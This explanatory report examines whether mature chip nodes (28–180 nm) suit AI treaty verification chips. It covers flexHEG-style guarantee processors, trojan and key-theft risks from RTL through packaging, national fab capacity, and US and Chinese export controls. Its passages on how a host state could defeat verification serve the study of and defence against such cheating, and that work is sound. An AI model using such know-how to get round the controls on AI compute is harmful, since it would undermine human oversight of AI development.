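# Mature process nodes for AI treaty verification chips that every party can make and inspect

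## What a treaty chip does and what a process node is

A treaty chip is a small chip that rival states would use to check each other's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs, or forbid the use of any model that has not passed agreed tests. Checking either rule requires information about the computation inside data centres full of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Satellite photographs show the building and its cooling plant but not the computation. Several proposals therefore put a device called a verification module next to the accelerators or on their network cables. The treaty chip is the part of this module that the rival states have to trust.

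A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length such as 28 nm or 5 nm. The newest accelerators are made on the smallest nodes, which very few plants can run. Treaty chips might not need the smallest nodes and could instead use mature ones, from 28 to 180 nm. The argument for this is that each major party has its own factory for mature nodes, and an inspector with a good microscope can see what the factory built.

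No AI agreement with hardware verification was in force in October 2026. In April, Ansari (2026) surveyed international proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found them still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

Article 7 of a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require the parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner would have to power the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms would keep confirming that it stays off. Under rules like these, a module would be of little use if nobody trusted it.

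The module would work alongside other means of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six layers of verification: security features inside the accelerators, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Treaty chips belong mainly to the network-tap and sensor layers. According to the paper, a full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

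### Why each state suspects the other's chip

The host state is the one whose data centres contain the module. It owns the accelerators, employs the guards and has unsupervised access to the device for years. The verifying state receives the module's reports and must decide whether to believe them. In an agreement between equals, each state is both a host and a verifier.

The verifying state fears that the module will report only permitted work while a banned training run is under way. The host state fears leaks, because the module sits close to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), source code and customers' data, and has a connection to a foreign government. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, identify another risk to the host: if the module can also switch accelerators off, a deliberate flaw in that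 mechanism might let the other bloc restrict them whenever it chose.

So it matters who builds the chip, and neither option satisfies both sides. If the verifying state builds it, a foreign device reads the host's traffic. If the host builds it, the inspected party both makes and operates the inspection device, and Baker and colleagues see the greatest need for hardware security in that case.

Similar suspicions have arisen before. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Arms control offers a closer parallel. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both could trust, though each trusted its own domestic chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*,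 a working draft, also reports that researchers failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. These claims deserve some caution, because neither text is a history of those efforts and both promote designs that need no shared silicon. The exception for minimal chips is still relevant, because a treaty chip could be quite minimal.

The same draft assumes a worst-case threat in which each side is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies, with the best offensive hackers in the world. It treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party made and assembled it at home. That rule, if correct, excludes a treaty chip at any process node. But elsewhere the draft notes that a state cheating on a treaty wants to stay hidden, and it borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating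 is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. By that standard, an imperfect chip can still be useful if attacking it carries a real risk of exposure.

### The jobs of a verification module

The simplest job is hashing. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a piece of data. Change one bit of the data and the hash changes, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to a large file. A network tap copies the traffic on a link; the module hashes that copy and sends only the hashes to the verifying state, while the host keeps the data. Later the verifying state picks hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a closed facility for checking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the arithmetic. If the host has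 misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200 that comes to 96%, however much traffic the data centre carries. The calculation is only as good as the hashes, which have to come from the real traffic. (Their own design, as the title suggests, tries to secure this without any processor that both sides trust.)

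A module can also check locally whether a rule was followed and sign the result. The chip signs by using a secret key to compute a tag, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. The signed report might state only that a training run stayed under its limit, and nothing about the model.

Distrust of the module itself creates other jobs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a processor built to the same specification, and that the device lock down if the processors' outputs differ. They concede that the mechanism comparing the outputs needs a protective enclosure that both blocs trust, or several nested enclosures. Because rules will change, the module also has to accept new software, but only software that the right parties have approved.

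The main published design that combines these jobs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) defines it as a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, fully open source so that all parties can audit it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the processor's duties. The processor takes measurements from the accelerator, which may include memory contents, instructions, network traffic and power draw. It checks them on the device against the agreed rules, so the sensitive data need not leave. If the work passes, the processor signs a certificate that the owner can show to others. It installs an update only when enough of the named stakeholders have signed it, and an update may change the rules for approving later ones. A stricter version also enforces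 the rules by requiring the accelerator to have a new licence periodically. The accelerator stops if the licence lapses or if the module's software is older than the licence allows.

A design with stronger guarantees places the processor directly on the accelerator's data path, as an "interlock" that all incoming data and instructions must pass through. Nobody then needs to trust the accelerator's internal workings or ask its designer to reveal them.

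Petrie and Aarne would like the chip to have a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, storage for months of logs, and enough computing power to double-check one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell, a recent Nvidia accelerator, though they say less computing power could work. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. An older process may be adequate for hashing the traffic on a single link but not for recomputing a slice of a Blackwell's work, which is a very different load. None of this exists as a finished product. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, while Ansari says on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, still needs research and development.

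### From RTL to wafer

Even if everyone can inspect a chip's design, the finished chip may not match it, because many people handle the chip between design and completion. A deliberate, hidden change made along the way is called a hardware trojan.

Engineers first describe the logic at register-transfer level (RTL), in program-like text that specifies the value each storage element takes at each clock tick. RTL is not tied to a particular factory, and a patient reader can follow it. A skilled saboteur would hide a flaw here as an innocent-looking design choice, such as a random number generator whose output the designer can predict. Design teams also license ready-made blocks from other firms, and these can bring flaws into the design.

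Synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates are standard cells, which are drawn in advance for one manufacturing process and come from its process design kit. The kit is the set of rules, transistor models and building blocks that a foundry (a plant that makes chips to other parties' designs) provides for that process. From this step on, the design fits only that foundry's process. Whoever supplies the software or the cells could secretly add gates, and a dozen extra would be hard to find in a netlist of several hundred thousand.

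Another program places the cells and draws the wires. It produces the layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, which holds the exact geometry of every layer. The layout also contains hard macros, which are blocks supplied as finished drawings, such as memories or the SerDes circuits that drive fast serial links. Sometimes the designers see only a macro's outline and the foundry fills in the rest, so neither state can learn what is inside by reading the RTL.

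A mask shop then writes the layers onto masks, glass plates that carry the pattern for each printing step. A chip in the 28 to 180 nm range needs a few dozen masks. On the finer processes, the shop first distorts the shapes to compensate for optical blur during printing, so checking a mask against the layout takes more than overlaying the two. An employee with access to the mask data could edit it at this stage.

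In the fab, machines shine light through each mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. They then etch the exposed pattern, deposit metal, or implant dopants, the impurity atoms that determine how silicon conducts. The fab builds the transistors first and then adds the layers of wiring on top, which takes a couple of months in all. A dishonest fab could substitute a different mask when making one batch of wafers, or alter the dopants without changing any drawn shape.

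The last steps are testing, cutting and packaging the chips, and loading the firmware and the secret key. A packager could put a different piece of silicon in the same package. Copying the key may be easier than tampering with the hardware. Anyone with a copy can sign false reports on an ordinary laptop, and the chip would still pass every inspection.

Either state could exploit nearly any of these steps. The verifying state would benefit from an extra circuit that leaks data, and the host would benefit from a predictable key. Each has to worry about the steps the other controls.

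To supervise production, Aarne and Petrie would station observers from each bloc in the factory, send chips to randomly chosen test sites and image a small sample in detail. They conclude that even an imperfect version would probably keep production from being the weakest link. Cankaya and colleagues are less optimistic, citing a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues which found that no single technique at the design or fabrication stage gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. These conclusions are compatible, because Aarne and Petrie assess several measures combined while the survey assesses each technique alone. But the combined approach relies heavily on inspecting the inside of finished chips. So does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which inspectors review the design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips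 implement it. Whether inspectors can do that depends greatly on how small the chips' features are.

### What "28 nm" means

A node's name used to give roughly the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. On a 180 nm process, the gate is about 180 nm long, and the closest wires are about 500 nm apart, centre to centre. On newer processes, the number no longer matches a physical length. It labels a generation and is chosen partly for marketing. The closest wires on a typical 28 nm process are about 90 nm apart, and neighbouring gates on a "5 nm" process are still about 50 nm apart.

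The shape of the transistor also changed. In a planar transistor, the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, lies flat in the surface of the wafer with the gate on top. When the transistor is made small enough, the gate can no longer fully control the current, and some leaks through even when the transistor is off. To reduce this leakage, chipmakers stood the channel up as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it. Intel brought fin-shaped transistors into production at 22 nm in the early 2010s, and the large foundries followed at 16 and 14 nm.

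The 28 nm node is the last widely used generation of flat, or planar, transistors. It is also about the last at which a factory can print most layers with a single exposure. At smaller nodes, foundries split dense layers across several masks, which raises costs. The boundary is not exact, since planar processes exist at 22 and 20 nm, but policy documents still use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* defines "legacy chips" as those made at 28 nm or larger.

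### The case for older nodes, and who has made it

One advantage of mature nodes is that many states can make the chips at home, so no party has to accept a part from its rival's foundry. China has subsidised this capacity heavily, and according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, American sanctions have done nothing to undermine it. Larger features are also easier to image layer by layer and compare with the layout. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that they know of no non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. They also expect the leading foundries and their governments to resist joint inspection of production, because it could expose trade secrets. Inspecting a twenty-year-old process would presumably put fewer secrets at risk.

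But an older chip is slower and larger and uses more power for the same work. Harack and colleagues expect the penalty to be worst for accelerators and their network hardware, which a module has to keep up with. The wide wires that help inspectors may also be easier for the host to probe or cut. Imaging a chip layer by layer destroys it at any node, so an inspector has to infer the state of the chip in the data centre from the destroyed sample.

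Hardly anyone has argued explicitly for using older nodes in treaty verification chips. Aarne and Petrie want samples imaged but do not specify a node for the guarantee processor. Harack and colleagues come closest. They observe that people can reliably image single-layer chips "built at much larger node sizes", and they advise designers either to solve cooperative production or to keep leading-edge chips out of the part of the system that everyone must trust. They give no range such as 28 to 180 nm. Their example of successful imaging is Intel's Pentium, a 1990s processor whose features were several times coarser than those of a 180 nm process, so it is weak evidence about whether 28 nm chips can be imaged reliably. They leave the practical limits of checking a finished chip to future work.

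## Which states can make chips at 28 to 180 nm

China and Taiwan make most of the world's mature-node chips, and the United States makes a small share. For a treaty, volume matters less than whether a state runs a suitable process at home. China runs every node in the range. American production covers the range less completely and is weakest at 28 nm.

### China

China produced 34% of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, according to TrendForce figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Its share of the market for 28 to 65 nm chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023. This growth seems to have outrun the forecasts: TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reported a projection of 33% by 2027. (One figure is output and the other is capacity, so the comparison is rough.)

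Newer projections disagree. The Congressional Research Service thinks China could produce over 38% of mature-node chips by 2030 or sooner. In December 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) projected that China would have about half of world capacity by 2029. USTR counted only logic chips and included plants that firms had merely announced, which probably explains much of the gap.

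Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest Chinese foundry, makes chips across the whole range. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* places its 28 nm production in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, and its 40 to 65 nm and 90 to 350 nm production at several sites. The trade site AnySilicon puts SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers that newer plants use. Perhaps 20,000 of those 12-inch wafers go to SMIC's most advanced lines. Four more plants, some finished and some under construction, would add about 340,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above.

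Chinese policy still classes 28 nm as an advanced technology. Several firms are expanding at that node, including SMIC, Nexchip and HLMC, a sister company of the foundry Hua Hong (Liang, *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*). Nexchip finished developing its 28 nm logic process only in March 2026 (TrendForce, *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry*, 2026), so SMIC is the safer example of volume production for now.

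### The United States

GlobalFoundries is the main American contract manufacturer on older nodes. Its larger US plant, in Malta, New York, can produce 400,000 12-inch wafers a year, according to GlobalFoundries' *GF At A Glance* (2026). Its second plant, in Burlington, Vermont, uses 8-inch wafers. SMIC's capacity is more than fourteen times the Malta plant's.

GlobalFoundries offers processes from 12 to 180 nm, but they are spread across several countries. Tom's Hardware lists Malta, New York, as a main site for a 12 nm process with fin-shaped transistors and a 22 nm process with flat ones, and Vermont for 90, 130 and 180 nm. The ordinary 28 nm process runs mainly in Dresden and Singapore. Making a 28 nm treaty chip in the United States would therefore require another manufacturer or a transfer of the process to Malta.

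Other manufacturers partly fill the gap. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, makes chips at roughly 65 to 14 nm, including 28 nm. SkyWater, an American foundry, offers 90 and 130 nm in Minnesota, and in 2025 it bought a plant in Austin that works at 65 to 130 nm. Texas Instruments runs large plants at 45 to 130 nm, but uses them for its own products.

The small American share of world output is a serious problem for carmakers in a shortage, but a treaty would need too few chips to strain any of these plants. Suppose it required a million chips, each 5 mm on a side. A 12-inch wafer would yield roughly 2,500 working chips of that size, so the order would take about 400 wafers, a thousandth of Malta's annual capacity. SMIC reportedly charged $1,500 to $2,500 for a 28 nm wafer in 2025. At those prices, the processed wafers would cost a million dollars or less, before masks, packaging and testing.

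### The other states

TechPowerUp reported that Taiwan had 49% of the world's mature-node capacity in 2023 and China had 29%, leaving 22% for all other countries, including the United States. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's second-largest foundry after TSMC, can process more than 400,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month. It makes 28 nm chips in Tainan and runs older nodes at several Taiwanese plants.

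Most 130 and 180 nm chips are made on 8-inch lines, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea have begun to close some of theirs. I-Connect007, a trade news site, reports that the ten largest foundries are using nearly 90% of their remaining 8-inch capacity in 2026, up from about 80% the year before. If a treaty depended on 180 nm chips, its parties would have to secure decades' worth of spares or pay someone to keep a line open.

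In the European Union, GlobalFoundries (2025) told the German lobby register that its Dresden plants made 22, 28, 40 and 55 nm wafers in 2024. STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian company, makes 28 nm chips at Crolles in France. Japan's 28 nm production is newer and comes from a TSMC-controlled plant in Kumamoto, while the Japanese firm Renesas makes chips at 40 nm.

Israel's own foundry, Tower Semiconductor, makes chips at 130 and 180 nm in its Israeli plant, and Intel makes advanced processors with fin-shaped transistors in the country. Russia's main producer, Mikron, makes chips at 90 to 180 nm. It has also claimed 65 nm, but there is no convincing evidence that it produces these chips in volume. India's government-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory runs a small 180 nm line. A much larger Indian plant at Dholera, a project of Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip, is meant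 to make chips at 28 to 110 nm.

Most of these states also have processes far smaller than 28 nm. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The right-hand column of the table, which leaves out fin-shaped transistors, is therefore more useful for a treaty chip.

| State | Smallest node in volume production | Smallest flat-transistor node within 28–180 nm |
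|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 nm class (Intel, Arizona) | 28 nm (Samsung, Texas) |
| China | 7 nm class (SMIC) | 28 nm (SMIC) |
| Taiwan | 2 nm (TSMC) | 28 nm (TSMC, UMC) |
| South Korea | 2 nm (Samsung) | 28 nm (Samsung) |
| Japan | 22 nm (TSMC-controlled plant; 16 and 12 nm also planned) | 28 nm (same plant) |
| European Union | 3 nm class (Intel, Ireland) | 28 nm (GlobalFoundries, STMicroelectronics) |
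| Israel | 7 nm class (Intel) | 130 nm (Tower) |
| Russia | 90 nm (Mikron) | 90 nm (Mikron) |
| India | 180 nm, in small volume | 180 nm (Semi-Conductor Laboratory) |

### Three meanings of "domestic"

A plant can count as domestic if it stands on the state's territory, if the state or its citizens own it, or if it could keep running without foreign machines, materials and staff. The table uses territory, and using either of the other definitions would change the results.

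GlobalFoundries' Malta plant is in the United States and makes chips for the US military. But according to the company's annual report for 2025, about 81% of GlobalFoundries is owned by Mubadala, an investment company of the government of Abu Dhabi, which can decide any shareholder vote. GlobalFoundries warns in the report that Mubadala's interests may conflict with those of other investors. The plant also relies on foreign materials, and the company's largest supplier of blank wafers is Soitec, a French firm.

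Ownership is just as complicated in China. UMC, a Taiwanese company, makes 28 nm chips in Xiamen. GlobalFoundries' *2026 Sustainability Report* (2026) shows a partnership in Guangzhou for 12-inch wafers, at a site that GlobalFoundries does not operate. The company plans to use this partnership to offer customers in China the same production quality as its own plants. Running one bloc's process in the other bloc's factory could be convenient for a treaty chip, since moving a design between unrelated foundries takes a lot of work.

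No state in the table can run a 28 nm plant entirely on its own resources. SMIC warns in its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) that few qualified suppliers exist anywhere for some of its core equipment, parts, software and raw materials. American firms hold over 40% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and American and Japanese firms together hold more than two-thirds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory*. Even the United States buys its lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, from the Netherlands and Japan. At coarser nodes, chipmakers have often acquired their processes from foreign companies too. Mikron acquired its 180 and 90 nm processes from STMicroelectronics, and India's laboratory acquired its 180 nm process from Tower.

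Of the three tests, location probably matters most for trust. A state can vet the staff of a plant on its own soil, guard the doors and search the building, whoever owns the shares. Dependence on foreign tools is a threat mainly to continuous production, and a plant that already has working machines could finish 400 wafers long before it ran short of parts. (Export controls could still make later batches difficult.)

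### Memory and masks

A treaty chip has to keep some information when the power is off, which ordinary logic transistors cannot do. It has to store at least a secret key and a record of its current software version, so that the host cannot quietly reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

The cheapest way to keep data on a chip without power is a bank of fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but not restore. Fuses are available at every node from 180 to 28 nm, and they are enough for a key or a counter that only goes up. Software and logs need rewritable memory, usually flash, which holds electric charge on an insulated gate. Writing to flash takes around ten volts, far more than a thin logic transistor can withstand. The foundry must therefore add sturdier transistors and several extra masks, and combining the two kinds of transistor gets harder as the logic shrinks. As a result, a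 foundry may offer 28 nm logic for years before it offers 28 nm flash on the same chip.

In China, SMIC reports that its low-leakage 28 nm logic process is in mass production for several customers, but its 28 nm flash process still lacks a finished process design kit. The flash project's name includes "SST", presumably for Silicon Storage Technology, a subsidiary of the American company Microchip that licenses flash designs. If so, SMIC's first 28 nm flash will depend on American technology. China has more options for flash at coarser nodes. Hua Hong makes chips with built-in flash at 90 and 55 nm, many of them for bank cards and small controllers.

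Among American companies, SkyWater has a 130 nm process that includes a flash-like memory, and GlobalFoundries offers magnetic memory on its 22 nm process. The magnetic memory is built among the wires and avoids the high voltages that flash needs. Tom's Hardware lists the 22 nm process at both Dresden and Malta, New York, but the listing does not establish that customers can get the memory from Malta. Outside the United States, UMC offers flash down to 28 nm, and STMicroelectronics has a 28 nm process with a memory that stores bits by melting and cooling a small piece of glassy material.

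Designers could also avoid the problem by keeping the key and the version counter in fuses and storing the encrypted, signed software and logs in a separate, ordinary flash chip. The host could erase the flash chip, but the erasure would be detectable, and the counter would reveal an old copy put in its place. A plain 28 nm logic process would then be enough, though inspectors would have another part to check.

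Masks are less of an obstacle. SMIC makes them as a service to its customers, and the American firm Photronics has mask shops in Idaho and Texas. A state that made its own wafers but bought the masks abroad would give a foreign supplier the chance to alter the pattern.

### Fabs cleared for secret work

Since 2004 the United States has accredited suppliers of custom chips for sensitive military systems through its Trusted Foundry programme, under the Defense Microelectronics Activity. According to a National Defense Industrial Association white paper, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), accredited plants follow either arms-export rules or the rules for secret information, and Category 1A, which covers manufacturing, essentially requires a clearance for secret work. Most foreign plants cannot get this clearance, and the paper reports that the requirements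 have also put off many American plants.

In 2017 the most advanced process in the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme was 32 nm, at a former IBM operation that GlobalFoundries had taken over. No other supplier in the programme went below 90 nm. The Pentagon nearly lost access to the IBM lines in that sale, but kept it by having GlobalFoundries run them through a US subsidiary. GlobalFoundries later sold the IBM plant at East Fishkill, New York, to onsemi. GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, now holds Category 1A accreditation, so 22 and 12 nm processes are available at a cleared fab. SkyWater's Minnesota plant, which runs 90 and 130 nm processes, has the same accreditation.

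China's arrangements are harder to see from outside. Firms working on classified military projects must pass a secrecy examination, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group has institutes with their own small chip lines. The American chipmakers' association SIA (2025) told US trade officials that Chinese procurement guidelines favour "secure and reliable" hardware, but these guidelines cover purchasing and do not certify factories.

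Accreditation is of limited use to a treaty. According to NDIA, a trusted foundry protects a design's confidentiality, so that nobody steals it, and its integrity, so that nobody changes it. A treaty chip with a published design needs little confidentiality except for its keys, but it does need integrity that the other side can check. US accreditation gives Beijing no evidence of that integrity, and could even hinder inspection. Aarne and Petrie want observers from both blocs on the factory floor, but GlobalFoundries says export rules require it to keep some technology even from certain employees. A government might have to set aside an uncleared line for treaty chips, or remove its military work before the observers arrive.

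### The smallest node the parties share

With flat transistors, 28 nm is the smallest node that the United States and China can both make on their own territory. China can rely on SMIC, which produces 28 nm logic in volume, while the United States depends mostly on a South Korean company's plant in Texas. GlobalFoundries could offer 22 nm from Malta instead, but that process puts an insulating layer under the transistors and has its own design rules, so the American and Chinese chips would differ in more than node size. If a treaty accepted fin-shaped transistors, the smallest shared node would be SMIC's 7 nm class, but the chips would be harder to inspect.

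Stricter requirements would limit the United States to coarser nodes. If it required an American-owned foundry that takes outside orders, the likely choice would be SkyWater's 65 nm process. Requiring a cleared, American-owned plant would mean using 90 nm, and requiring rewritable memory on the same chip would mean using 130 nm. China has processes at all of these nodes.

If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the European Union joined the United States and China in the treaty, the most advanced node every party could make would still be 28 nm. It would be 90 nm with Russia, 130 nm with Israel and 180 nm with India, at least until India's Dholera plant is in volume production. These limits apply only if every party insists on making its own chips. A country without a suitable fab could accept chips from both the United States and China and focus on inspecting them. Both sets would be compromised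 only if both countries cheated, whether together or separately.

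## Export controls on tools, software and designs for older nodes

Every state with 28 nm plants imports some of the machines in them, so its ability to make a treaty chip depends partly on what foreign governments let it buy. As of early December 2026, China can still buy most of what it needs for nodes of 28 nm and above, though a bill before the US Congress would block many of those purchases. Russia has had almost no legal access to Western chipmaking equipment since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

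### The American threshold

The current US rules, issued by the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began in October 2022. The strictest ones apply to plants that make "advanced-node" chips. Logic counts as advanced if the process is 16 or 14 nm or smaller, or if the transistors are not flat. Flat-transistor chips made at 28 nm or on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process are outside the definition. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* gives the limits for memory as below 18 nm for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for flash.

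BIS drew the line there deliberately. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it told critics that it had used a "scalpel approach" to avoid unduly disrupting commercial trade. BIS applied the same line to foundries in January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, US authorities now presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat, is a restricted data-centre processor, and the foundry must rebut that presumption before exporting the chip. A treaty chip with flat transistors avoids this presumption.

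The rules for companies that took American chip subsidies use a different threshold. The federal definition of a "legacy semiconductor" covers flat-transistor logic of the 28 nm generation or older, so a 22 nm chip is neither advanced nor legacy. A chip of any node also loses legacy status if the government considers it critical to national security, which could easily happen to a treaty chip.

The central export provision is section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which applies to each plant separately. An exporter who knows that a Chinese plant makes advanced chips needs a licence to send the plant anything under US jurisdiction for chip production, even for an older line. An exporter who does not know which nodes the plant runs still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software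 and technology. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse the licence. China would therefore do well to make treaty chips in a plant that runs only older processes and can document this.

One clause of section 744.23 requires exporters to get a licence before sending any item on the US control list to China for developing or producing chipmaking tools, including many older kinds of tool. The clause applies whatever the node of the final chip. As a result, an American firm can sell a part to an unlisted Chinese 28 nm plant more easily than to a Chinese company that builds machines for that plant.

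### Named companies and foreign-made tools

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for American goods. SMIC has been on it since December 2020, and the requirement covers its old production lines as well as its new ones. Licences for older nodes are easier to get, but SMIC depends on BIS continuing to grant them.

In December 2024 BIS added 140 names to the Entity List and changed 14 entries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. For some of these companies, American jurisdiction now extends to tools made abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a foreign tool can fall under US law if it was made using American technology or software, or if it contains a chip made with an American tool. BIS presumes that every chip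 in the world was made with an American tool, so even one chip inside a machine is a warning sign. The rule largely exempts shipments from countries that run their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 would extend the list much further, to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough. An unlisted joint venture in which SMIC holds 51% would need the same licences as SMIC. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

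The United States agreed to the suspension as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

### China's controls on materials

China's suspended rare-earth rules, announced in October 2025, treated older nodes more leniently, as the American rules do. They called for case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below. China's earlier licensing rules remain in force and cover yttrium, which toolmakers use to coat the inside of plasma etching chambers. A mature-node plant needs very little yttrium, but its suppliers cannot easily do without it.

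China has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. Neither metal matters much for a treaty chip, because ordinary silicon logic contains no gallium and uses germanium mainly to strain some transistors at 28 nm and similar nodes.

China also has a list of foreign companies that may not receive dual-use goods. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended for 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, during which Chinese exporters may apply for licences to supply them. China and the United States can therefore each interrupt the other's supplies at short notice, which is a good reason to make all the treaty's chips early.

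### Lithography

Lithography is the input that depends most on the choice of node. The relevant machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nm. Dry machines project the pattern through air, while immersion machines print finer lines by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Foundries need immersion for the densest layers at about 45 nm and below, so a 28 nm chip requires it and a 65 to 180 nm chip does not.

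Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred ASML, the leading lithography company, from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced it makes. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for the best immersion machines. A US rule that year also covered somewhat less accurate immersion models if they contained any American parts, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models. It has evidently granted many licences, since ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. The Dutch controls still do not cover dry machines.

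Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some immersion lithography tools. Nikon and Canon, both Japanese, make lithography machines, though Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China* names ASML as China's main source of immersion tools and Nikon as a smaller one.

China's own dry lithography machines can reach roughly 65 nm, judging by specifications that its industry ministry published in 2024. Several Chinese firms are working on immersion machines, but none of these is publicly known to have been used for volume production at 28 nm. Russia is much further behind. Its first modern domestic machine, developed with a Belarusian company, prints features of 350 nm, twice the size of the coarsest node considered here. The Russian chipmaker Mikron relies on old imported machines.

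### Etching, deposition and measurement

American limits on etching and deposition machines mostly concern techniques for advanced nodes, such as cobalt wiring, but some also affect mature nodes. One company complained to BIS that a limit on tungsten deposition tools covered machines that foundries use for mature chips.

Chinese substitutes are strongest in etching and deposition tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* (2024) reports that some etching tools from the Chinese firm AMEC work at 28 nm and even 5 nm. Naura and Piotech supply etching or deposition tools in volume. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of all chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Russia makes etching and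 deposition machines in small numbers.

Measurement tools check line widths, the alignment of layers and defects on the wafer. The American company KLA dominates this market. Chinese firms such as Skyverse sell alternatives, with more success at older nodes. The Netherlands added some measurement equipment to its licensing rules in April 2025, again aimed at advanced production. A fab filling a treaty order of a few hundred wafers could tolerate poor measurement by making extra wafers and discarding the bad ones, though no commercial fab would want to do this for long.

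### Spare parts and servicing

A lithography machine needs regular replacement parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers. American engineers may service even restricted types of tool in China, as long as the plant does not make advanced chips. Parts for SMIC require a licence because the company is on the Entity List, but its older lines have kept running.

Many tools and design programs need a digital key that expires, so a maker can also disable them remotely by declining to renew it. BIS treats a renewal key like the software it unlocks. A country that has stockpiled machines could still lose some of their functions this way. Russian chipmakers already manage without official support by using second-hand parts and intermediaries. That may be enough to run a 90 or 180 nm line at small volume, but it gives an adversary more opportunities to tamper with the equipment.

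### Design software and licensed blocks

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate electronic design automation (EDA), the software that turns a chip's description into a layout. All three do most of their EDA work in the United States. Section 744.23 restricts the software only for advanced chips that China will manufacture, so designing a 28 nm chip needs no licence unless a listed company is involved.

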